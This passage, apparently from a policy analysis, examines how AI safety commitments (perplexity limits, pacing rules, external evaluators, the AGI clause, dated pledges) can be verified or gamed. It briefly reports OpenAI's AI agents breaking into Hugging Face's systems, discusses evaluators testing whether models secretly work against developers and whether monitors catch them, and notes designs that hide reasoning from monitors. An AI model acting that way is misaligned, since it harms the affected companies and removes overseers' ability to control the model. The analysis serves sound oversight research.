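Better algorithms weaken the link further. Suppose they cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third every year. An ability that first took 10^26 operations would take about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years and 3.7 × 10^24 after three. By then a developer could reproduce it without crossing either threshold. A fixed threshold also continues to cover older models that are no longer a concern. Caputo notes that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, already qualifies under the European rule. The Commission can change the threshold, but each change requires a new judgment about which models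 are dangerous, and the threshold was supposed to replace that judgment.

### Revenue

Illinois' SB 315 sets a revenue threshold of $500 million. California's SB 53 uses the same amount to identify the large frontier developers that have the heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework. SB 53 counts the gross revenue of the developer and its affiliates in the previous calendar year.

Accountants already measure revenue, and false accounts can bring penalties unrelated to AI. A listed company has to publish its revenue, though a private one may show it only to its investors and the tax authorities. If the threshold counts affiliates' revenue, a company can't stay below it by selling through an affiliate, but it could still delay some sales until January or license its model to an independent partner that sells it.

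Revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up can raise billions from investors and train a powerful model before it has any customers, and a developer that gives its model away may earn almost nothing from it. A revenue trigger can also take effect late. If a company's sales rise from $200 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027, a rule based on the previous year's revenue does not apply to it until 2028.

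Revenue makes more sense as a measure of who can afford to comply, since a revenue threshold spares universities and small firms the cost of rules designed for large companies. A law that covers only developers with both high compute and high revenue will have fewer false alarms than a law that uses either measure alone. It will also miss more developers that it should cover, because a developer is exempt if it stays below either threshold.

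### Pachocki's proposal to use prediction error

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed measuring the results of training instead of its inputs. His OpenAI essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text it has not seen. They would promise not to exceed a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached "a certain concrete milestone".

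*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model that has seen "I" gives "really" a probability of 0.5 as the next word, then gives "like" 0.25 and "chocolate" 0.8. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, 0.77, is the log-perplexity. Lower is better, since a model that gave every correct word a probability of 1 would score zero.

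OpenAI tests its models on a snapshot of its own computer code, which Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes as fixed and kept out of training. The third column below converts each score into the probability the model typically gives the correct token (a geometric mean).

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Ability that OpenAI associates with it |
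|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| A future model | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Small changes in the score have come with large changes in ability. Pachocki expects the range from 0.68 to 0.70 to bring further "transformative capabilities", but he doesn't know what they will be, and he says nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at the earlier scores. He is therefore extrapolating from a few points to choose where a limit might go. An alarm at 0.70 would usefully warn people that a model was in unfamiliar territory, but they still wouldn't know which dangers to expect.

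Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute, which is that it falls when a better algorithm produces a better model from the same number of operations. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus preferred it for this reason, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

### Making two firms' scores comparable

Models from different firms divide text into tokens differently, and log-perplexity is an average per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the negative log-probabilities add up to 760 for each. The first model divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and scores 0.76. The second divides it into 1,300 and scores 0.58, which looks far beyond Pachocki's next range.

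This problem affects the companies that would have to agree to a limit. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would put Anthropic's models closer to any limit. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this is easy, and the arithmetic supports them. If the passage is 4,000 bytes long, both models score 0.27 bits per byte, however they divide it into tokens.

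Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, also suggested bits per byte when he published a score for the MAI-2 base model (a base model has been through pretraining only). The model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores are comparable because Microsoft had OpenAI's permission to use the test and divides text in the same way as OpenAI. Suleyman called this a special case.

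Besides using a common unit, firms would need to test their models on the same text, make sure that no model had trained on it, give each model the same amount of preceding text, and test at the same stage of training. The choice of text matters because a firm that trains mostly on code will predict code well. OpenAI's code is an odd choice for other firms, and Pachocki acknowledges that code is a poor guide to the general abilities of OpenAI's own early models.

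The text would also have to stay secret. A developer that wants to stay under a limit has a reason to do badly on the test, and if it knows the text, it can train a model to predict those passages badly. An independent body could hold the text and run the test inside each company. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests that a third party could make a shared test fairly easily.

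Getting companies to publish their figures may be harder than measuring them. OpenAI admits that its figures help competitors see where it stands. Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public, and thezvi notes that securities law could make it risky for the company to release such numbers before 14 December 2026.

### What a perplexity limit would miss

In OpenAI's own figures, thezvi observes, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same on this measure, although they are almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training and from reasoning models. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score might not have stopped any of it. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI changed how its models divide text during those years and may not have corrected for it.

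The scores then improved steeply in 2026. Caputo had suggested in January 2025 that pretraining might be hitting a wall, and Raschka takes the new figures as evidence that it has not. But Caputo's warning to regulators is still sound, because for nearly three years a rule based only on pretraining would have missed most of what changed. Pachocki acknowledges this limitation, noting that step-by-step reasoning makes a model much more capable without reducing its perplexity. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing base models are good enough that later training alone could produce an AI researcher better than any human.

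Developers could also game the measure deliberately. Larsen and colleagues give the example of an extremely capable model that never writes the letter "Z". It gives every token containing a "Z" a probability of zero, so its perplexity on any text that includes one is infinite. Anyone would notice that, but a milder handicap could be enough. Suppose a model scores 0.68, and its developer lowers the probability of the correct token from 0.5 to 0.0001 in one place out of every hundred. The score rises to about 0.77, which makes a model in Pachocki's next range look like one that OpenAI already has.

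To catch this, auditors would have to read the training methods and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out whatever the developer had hidden. Some cases would remain unclear, because a developer might have good technical reasons for changes that could affect the score, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once or dividing text in a new way. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that it must be easy to raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities a developer cares about. Davidmanheim replied that most plausible alternatives are easier to game, though he agreed that deliberate sabotage on a known test would be trivial.

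Another difficulty is that nobody knows the floor, the lowest possible score. Even a perfect model could not predict every token, because people make some arbitrary choices when they write code. If the floor is 0.6, an improvement from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38 percent of the avoidable error. If the floor is 0.3, it removes 13 percent. Pachocki expects small gains in perplexity to mean larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor, so a limit may be much closer than it looks.

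It is harder to measure when the promised restraint should end than when it should begin. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to the tools that monitor a model's written reasoning. According to a Reuters report relayed by International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), he does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he also set no first limit or date. Under such an agreement, auditors could therefore check the number that triggers the restraint, but the parties could still dispute whether monitoring had become good enough to end it.

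Larsen and colleagues still support a limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance. Their main worry is that companies would keep finding better algorithms without using them in larger models. If someone stole those algorithms, or the limit ended, progress could jump. They think the time gained is probably worth that risk, and that companies could amend a weak first standard as people found its flaws. But they prefer other ways of slowing AI development.

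### Four ways to limit the pace by law

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, set out four options for the US government in *How to pace the US frontier*. The group considers how auditors would check each option and how companies might get round it.

| Option | Example of the rule | Who checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power goes to serving outside customers | Auditors or government | Companies can stockpile data for later training |
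| Minimum shares | At least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research | Auditors with extensive access | Work for customers can feed back into new models |
| Older models only | AI used in AI research must have finished training at least nine months ago | Auditors who can see what the AI is doing | Unclear which tasks count as AI research |
| Risk ceiling | Less than 1% existential risk a month | Several independent assessors | Depends on judgment, and companies will press for low estimates |

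The minimum shares are a proxy based on how a company uses its computing power. In the example, they would leave only 5 percent of it for making models more capable. The group would bar companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on what their customers do, so that work for customers doesn't feed back into new models.

The group's rule for safety research requires companies to publish the results and most of the code, so that auditors don't have to decide what counts as safety. That decision would be very hard and would cause constant disputes, because much research makes models both safer and more capable. A company that used the share set aside for safety on ordinary product research would pay the whole cost and give the benefit to its rivals. Auditors would mainly check that the work had been published, though they would also rule on requests to keep parts of it secret. Requiring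 too much publication could make the research less useful, since a company may not want to test safety methods on its best models if that reveals how they work. The group therefore suggests starting the share at about 5 percent.

The rule about older models uses a date, but its effect depends on the speed of progress. If AI ability doubles every year, a nine-month delay leaves researchers with tools that are 1.7 times weaker than the newest ones. If it doubles every four months, the tools are almost five times weaker. As with if-then commitments, people who doubt the danger can accept the rule because they expect it to have little effect.

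Of the four, only the risk ceiling limits the danger directly. It would let a company move quickly with strong evidence of safety, and would reward safer methods even if they were less efficient. The example figure also shows how far the group thinks the world is from ordinary safety standards. If three companies each ran an independent 1 percent risk every month, the chance that at least one of them caused a catastrophe would reach about 40 percent in 17 months. For comparison, AI Futures Project cites the US aviation regulator's upper bound for a catastrophic failure, which is one in a billion per flight hour.

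AI Futures considers a risk ceiling the best option if it is run well, but also the hardest to run well. A biased assessor can always claim to have made an honest judgment, whereas a false figure for computing power is easier to recognize as false. Simpler rules that set fixed shares of computing power gain most of their extra time while models are still relatively weak, but the group thinks time will be worth more later, when the danger is greater and AI can do more of the safety work.

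All four options need a starting point. The group is confident that strict limits should begin at roughly the stage it calls "Automated Coder", when a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median estimates for that stage range from 2027 to 2030. Outsiders cannot observe this preference directly, and the group warns that more dangerous stages may have passed by the time everyone agrees that this one has arrived. It recommends starting moderate trials immediately, first by requiring companies to devote 5 to 20 percent of their computing power to safety research.

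## Who decides whether a condition has been met

Someone has to decide whether each of the triggers described so far has been met, even when the trigger is a count of computing operations. Under most frontier safety frameworks the developer decides, although it bears the consequences if the condition is met. Other judges would have less at stake, but most would also know less or find out later.

| Judge | What it can see | Who pays it | Whether it can publish | What follows from an adverse finding |
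|---|---|---|---|---|
| The promisor | Anything inside the company | The company | Yes, and it chooses what | Whatever its own policy prescribes |
| A reviewer it appoints | What the company hands over | The company or the reviewer's donors | Often only with the company's approval | The company decides |
| An embedded evaluator | Internal systems and staff, within agreed limits | The company or the evaluator's donors | On the best terms, yes, apart from redactions | The company decides, under more public scrutiny |
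| A licensed auditor | What the law entitles it to see | Usually the company | Depends on the law | A refusal to certify, or a report to the regulator |
| A regulator | What it has the power to demand | Taxpayers | Usually, apart from trade secrets | A fine or an order, if the law provides for one |
| A court | What it orders the parties to disclose | Taxpayers and the parties | Usually, in a public judgment | A binding order, damages or a penalty |

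The judges at the bottom of the table are the hardest to ignore and generally the slowest. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. That summer, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A court can order OpenAI to produce records that no invited reviewer has seen. But if a company promises to hold back a model until its safeguards are adequate, someone has to decide whether they are adequate before the release, and courts normally rule long afterwards.

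Licensed auditors of frontier models are still mostly a proposal. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for them on 30 November 2026. Under his proposal, government agencies or licensed organisations would test each frontier model, and regulators could block its release, its use inside the company or even its training if they found the risk unacceptable.

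### The AGI clause

From 2019, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to last only until OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Billions of dollars depended on this hidden condition. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause through the companies' announcements.

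The charter doesn't specify which work counts or how to measure it. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a more concrete test the year before. Under that test, AGI would arrive when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Because the systems only had to be capable of earning that much, someone would still have had to forecast their profits rather than just check the accounts.

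At first, OpenAI alone could declare that it had reached AGI, and it stood to gain by doing so because Microsoft's rights would then lapse. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an "independent expert panel" would verify any declaration, but the announcement didn't name the panel's members or explain who would choose them (OpenAI, 2025). The same agreement set dates for some of Microsoft's rights, and an amendment in April 2026 moved further toward dates (OpenAI, 2026).

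| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, even after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
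| Microsoft's cloud as the only outlet for access to OpenAI's models through an API | Until AGI | Ended |

In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved had not changed. In April, the revenue payments became "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded from this phrase that the clause was no longer in force. That is the natural reading, but the April announcement does not mention the research methods, so part of the clause may remain in the unpublished contract.

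The panel would have acted only after OpenAI declared AGI. This protected Microsoft, because OpenAI had a reason to declare too early. A safety commitment instead gives the developer a reason to declare a crossing too late. A panel that met only after a declaration would reduce false alarms but would not catch crossings the developer failed to declare. To be useful for safety, it would have to examine models that the developer believes are below the threshold.

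Microsoft and OpenAI had good lawyers, a great deal of money at stake and far more information than the public. They tried a general definition of AGI, a profit figure and a panel, then chose dates. This is some evidence that the AGI condition was unworkable. The Decoder notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called AGI "not a super useful term" only months before the companies agreed on the panel. But they also had commercial reasons for the change, including OpenAI's wish to sell through other cloud providers.

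Dates also suit a revenue agreement better than a safety commitment, because a contract can cap payments but not the harm from a dangerous model. If OpenAI builds AGI in 2028, it will keep paying Microsoft for two more years, but only up to the cap.

### Reviewers the company invites

Anthropic's policy requires outside review of its Risk Reports only in narrow cases involving highly capable models, but the company has invited METR to review several reports anyway. For the first review, in October 2025, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, along with an internal team's draft critique. METR also questioned key employees in writing and in interviews.

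A later review, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, covers part of the February 2026 Risk Report. METR could draw on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and on answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark each conclusion that relied on private evidence, so readers can tell which conclusions they have to take on trust because they can't check the evidence.

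These reviews arrive late. According to METR's own list, it published its review of that section on 8 May and its review of the same section of the August report on 5 November, each more than two months after the report. Since Anthropic issues a Risk Report every three to six months, an outside review may appear shortly before the next report replaces the one it covers. The review can still improve the next report, but it comes too late to affect a release that the earlier report supported.

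OpenAI has also used outside reviewers for years. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes their job as confirming claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards, or adding evidence to them. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. METR disclosed this at the top of its post. A favourable review on such terms is weaker evidence than it looks, because readers don't know whether an unfavourable one would have been published.

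In a more intrusive review between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test the system that monitors its AI agents for misbehaviour. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could study internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they worked under escort and on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

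The researchers found several weaknesses that OpenAI had not known about. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, 72 days after the work ended. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI told the researchers it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified the fixes.

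The exercise was worth doing because it found problems that the company's own staff had missed, but it would not have been enough to verify a conditional promise. Suppose OpenAI had promised to halt work until its monitoring was sound. The reviewers established that the monitoring was not sound in July, but the public had only OpenAI's word that it was sound in October. OpenAI resumed training its most capable models three weeks before the summary appeared. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says the company had tightened its security first.

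### What "employee-like access" has meant

An embedded evaluator works inside the company for a longer period and can follow up on anything that looks wrong. In September 2026 Amodei pledged to give independent evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and Altman promised the same.

By 15 October Anthropic had started giving METR, an outside evaluator, employee-level access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and a company understand about the company's systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models.

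Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can object to these publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. METR's right to publish makes outsiders more likely to hear about a breach, but METR has no power to block Anthropic's actions.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers of evaluator that the company is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the part of the August Risk Report on chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge.

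OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The details in this table come from the company's announcement and from thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | A team of six for four months |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
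| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | One run only; a second assessment awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; cannot publish results about models used only internally |

These are serious investigations by capable groups, but the assessors have much less access than employees do. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to its employees. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others,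 that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired went further, arguing that these terms make it easy for the company to hide whatever it wants. They had worked closely with METR on its report about Hugging Face, and OpenAI said it dismissed them over the sharing of information with outside collaborators. They may have a grievance, but their criticism is based on terms that anyone can read. Their dismissal could make current staff more cautious about what they tell an assessor, whatever the formal rules allow.

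OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a procedure, called attestation, for handling what employees say. Apollo may publish something it learned in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, which is better than silence. If OpenAI also declines for innocent reasons, such as protecting a trade secret, readers will learn little from any single refusal, though a long series would be harder to explain that way.

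### What the law requires

None of these arrangements came from a legal duty to give outsiders access. Such duties are beginning to appear in law, though most concern whether a company has published and followed a procedure.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring independent tests. Signing it is voluntary and is one way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign agree to test models that pose systemic risk and to have qualified outside evaluators test them too. A developer can skip the outside tests if the model is similar enough to one that it has already shown to be safe, or if it looked for qualified evaluators and could not find any.

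The AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers than any evaluator has. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53 does not require an audit, but a large developer must explain how much it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own safety framework. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that mistakenly says a model is below a threshold therefore doesn't break this rule if the statement was honest and reasonable.

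The content of the framework also matters, because the developer writes it. thezvi points out that Anthropic has a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A developer could put its more cautious promises in a voluntary policy and give the state a document that is easier to satisfy. The penalty for not following a framework would then probably not apply to those promises.

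Illinois' SB 315 goes beyond California's law by requiring independent audits from 2028. Two California bills from 2025 deal with who would do such work. An early version of SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models and given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with a state agency and meet independence standards, and would let people report auditors for misconduct. AB 1405's standards would complement SB 813's certification, because a certificate that protects a company in court gives it a strong reason to look for a lenient auditor.

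The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no legal force. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). The signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They will also "aim" to have an independent committee of each board meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Outsiders will be able to check whether each company has hired an auditor by the deadline, but that won't tell them what the auditor may examine.

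### Following the procedure and being right

An auditor can ask whether a company followed its own procedure or whether its decision was correct. The first question covers whether the company ran the tests on time, had the right person sign the decision and published the report. Anthropic's three-day delay in finishing a round of tests was a procedural error. Its decision that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher was a judgment, which an auditor could assess only by studying the model and the evidence from staff.

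A company can follow every step of its testing procedure and still miss that a model is dangerous. Suppose developers test 100 dangerous models. They follow their procedures for 80 of them and miss the danger in 40 percent of those. They skip steps for the other 20 and miss the danger in 80 percent.

| Outside check | Dangerous models that developers still miss |
|---|---|
| None | 48 |
| An auditor makes sure that developers never skip a step | 40 |
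| A reviewer catches half of all the missed models | 24 |

In this made-up case, perfect compliance with procedure removes only 8 of the 48 misses. If developers skipped steps for 80 of the models instead of 20, perfect compliance would cut the misses from 72 to 40, nearly as low as the reviewer's 36. Checking procedure therefore helps most when companies are careless and least when they are careful but the science is poor. The ambiguous biology tests at Anthropic suggest that poor science is a large part of the problem.

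METR reviews Anthropic's Risk Reports to judge whether the evidence supports the company's conclusions. OpenAI's four new assessors also focus on how models behave and whether tests would catch misbehaviour. thezvi objects that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. That check needs less scientific skill but more access to internal records and messages, and OpenAI has not granted that access.

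A developer could promise to wait until a named reviewer has published a statement that the developer's safeguards are adequate, instead of promising to wait until they are adequate. Anyone could then check whether the statement exists. Judging the safeguards would still be difficult, but the reviewer would do it instead of the developer.

When a commitment depends on reviewers' approval, it matters a great deal how many of them must approve. Suppose that each of three reviewers has a 20 percent chance of clearing a dangerous model, and that their mistakes are independent. If the developer needs approval from any one of them, it has a 49 percent chance of getting a dangerous model through. If it needs all three, the chance falls below 1 percent. But if each reviewer also has a 20 percent chance of rejecting a safe model, only 51 percent of safe models would pass all three. Naming one reviewer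 in advance keeps both error rates at 20 percent. Real reviewers use similar tests and would tend to make the same mistakes, so a second or third opinion would add less than these figures suggest.

### What limits outside review

Companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. Details of a model's training could help a rival, and details of a safeguard could help an attacker. Attackers can also target evaluators. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its systems, though METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

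Having evaluators work on site with company equipment reduces this danger, as does a waiting period before they can join a competitor. Neither solves the harder problem that evaluators may need to know a trade secret to do their job. A new model design, for example, could let an AI system do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which would make the system harder to monitor. METR's access at Anthropic excludes model design. If evaluators can object publicly to a redaction, readers learn that something relevant is missing, but they still have to guess how much it matters.

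Evaluators' dependence on AI companies is a problem even when the companies don't pay them. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and may not invite back one that embarrasses them. To their credit, the companies have so far invited groups that criticise them. But outsiders can't tell how much an evaluator has held back to keep its access.

The problem is worse when the company pays its evaluator. Anthropic has written that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic will directly pay Accenture, one of its evaluators, and that the two already run a joint business group. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic for its survival, but it has a business relationship to protect. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that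 embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funds. A regulator could go further by choosing the auditor and collecting the fee, so the company could neither reward a lenient auditor nor drop a strict one.

There may also be too few people who can judge whether a condition has been met. In the autumn of 2026 METR had six employees inside Anthropic, was reviewing sections of the company's Risk Report and investigating its security incidents, and had agreed to assess OpenAI's largest training run. METR was thus a main source of outside evidence on two competing developers, and a gap in its methods would leave the same gap in what the public knows about both.

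METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, and Apollo, Transluce and SecureBio are also gaining experience. Money can pay for more staff, but the people who best understand frontier models often work for the developers, and hiring them creates new conflicts of interest. The shortage of qualified evaluators also weakens the law, because the European Code excuses a developer that cannot find one. A stricter rule would treat that failure as a reason to delay the model, which would give developers an interest in there being enough evaluators and require them to start looking well before release.

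## Fixed dates and waiting periods in AI: what a date settles and what it leaves to check

A commitment tied to a date avoids disputes over who should judge whether its trigger has been met, but outsiders still have to check whether it was kept. AI companies' dated pledges range from publishing a document, which anyone can check, to allocating computing power internally, which almost nobody can.

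### Publishing on time

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had one. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the final week. Others, including Mistral, Inflection and Zhipu, missed the deadline. Anyone could check this on the companies' websites, and The Midas Project, a watchdog group, kept a public tally.

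The burst of last-minute publishing suggests that the deadline had some effect, but it also shows that a company can meet a date with unfinished work. Elon Musk's company xAI posted a draft on the day the summit opened. The draft covered only models that xAI had not yet begun to develop, and the company said it would release a revised version within three months, by 10 May. It missed that date, as The Midas Project soon pointed out, and published the revised version in August.

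Outsiders could date this breach to the day without knowing anything about xAI's models. However, the company faced few consequences beyond some bad press. A date makes a breach obvious, but somebody still has to penalize it. The deadline also set no standard for quality, so a weak framework published on 9 February would have counted as compliance, while a strong one published a month later would not.

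### A fifth of OpenAI's computers

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team, to be used over the next four years. The team was to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. The pledge looked precise because it gave a percentage and a period.

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after its two leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The public learned this only because people left and talked. Until then, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI was keeping its word.

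The pledge's wording would have been a problem even for someone with full access to the records. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in July 2023, it might have owed the team 20 units throughout the four years, or the equivalent of 20 units for one year, spread over four, which is a quarter as much. Because the pledge covered only capacity OpenAI had already secured, the team's share of the total would also shrink as OpenAI added capacity. If capacity tripled every year, 20 units would fall from 20 percent of the total to less than 1 percent in three years.

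A total promised over four years also lets a company put off delivering it. A company that has delivered almost nothing after one year can say it will catch up, and nobody can prove otherwise until catching up has become impossible. Yearly minimums, with an auditor checking the records each quarter, would have shown the shortfall much sooner.

### The six-month letter of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training "systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. More than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed it, according to Nautilus. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key companies, but it did not explain how to verify it. No major developer agreed to the pause.

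Verification would have been difficult even if they had agreed. In April 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. The company hadn't started its next large training run, which from outside looked much like compliance. If a developer begins a large run every 18 months and each run takes five months, a six-month pause that starts at a random time will fall entirely between two runs about 39 percent of the time. In those cases the developer can keep its promise without changing its plans, and outsiders cannot learn from its conduct what it would do if the pause interfered with those plans.

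The description of the banned activity was also flawed. Nobody knows exactly how powerful a model will be until it is trained, so a developer could sincerely expect a training run to produce a model less powerful than GPT-4 and end up with a more powerful one.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants a speed limit. He is concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps to build a better successor until people can no longer follow what is happening. Anthropic has therefore adopted a waiting period of 14 days between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research on upcoming models, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

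Amodei also wants the law to require a longer wait. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), it would last about 60 to 90 days and apply to frontier models with large gains in ability, and the responsible agency could extend it. Researchers would have that time to study a new model before it began to shape the next one.

The company can keep using its previous model for research during the wait, so it loses less time than the wait lasts. If the new model would make research s times as fast as the old one does, a wait of T days sets the company back by T × (1 − 1/s) days.

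| Research speed with the new model, compared with the old | Lost in a 14-day wait | Lost in a 60-day wait | Lost in a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2.3 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 12.6 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The top row is probably closest to the present. In November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that Anthropic's own use of AI probably accounted for around 80 percent of the speed-up. That is the combined effect of several generations of models, so one new model is likely to add much less, and a 14-day wait would set Anthropic back a few days at most. One attraction of the rule is that the setback grows as models become better at research, which is when people most need the time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan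 to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that Anthropic may lengthen its wait, and that Amodei thinks even a short one stops a new model from going straight to work on the next generation.

The 14 days begin when training ends, but training has several stages, and developers often save usable versions along the way. Read literally, the rule would let a company use an unfinished version for research and start counting only when it declared the model complete. A clearer starting point would be an event that leaves a record, such as the first time anyone inside the company uses the model for anything other than testing. The wait would still change nothing if the company needed two weeks for safety tests anyway.

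The rule also depends on a condition, because it covers only models that advance the frontier, and Anthropic decides which ones do. Under the proposed law, somebody would have to decide what counts as a large gain, and a developer could avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. Ten improvements of about 7 percent each would double a model's ability.

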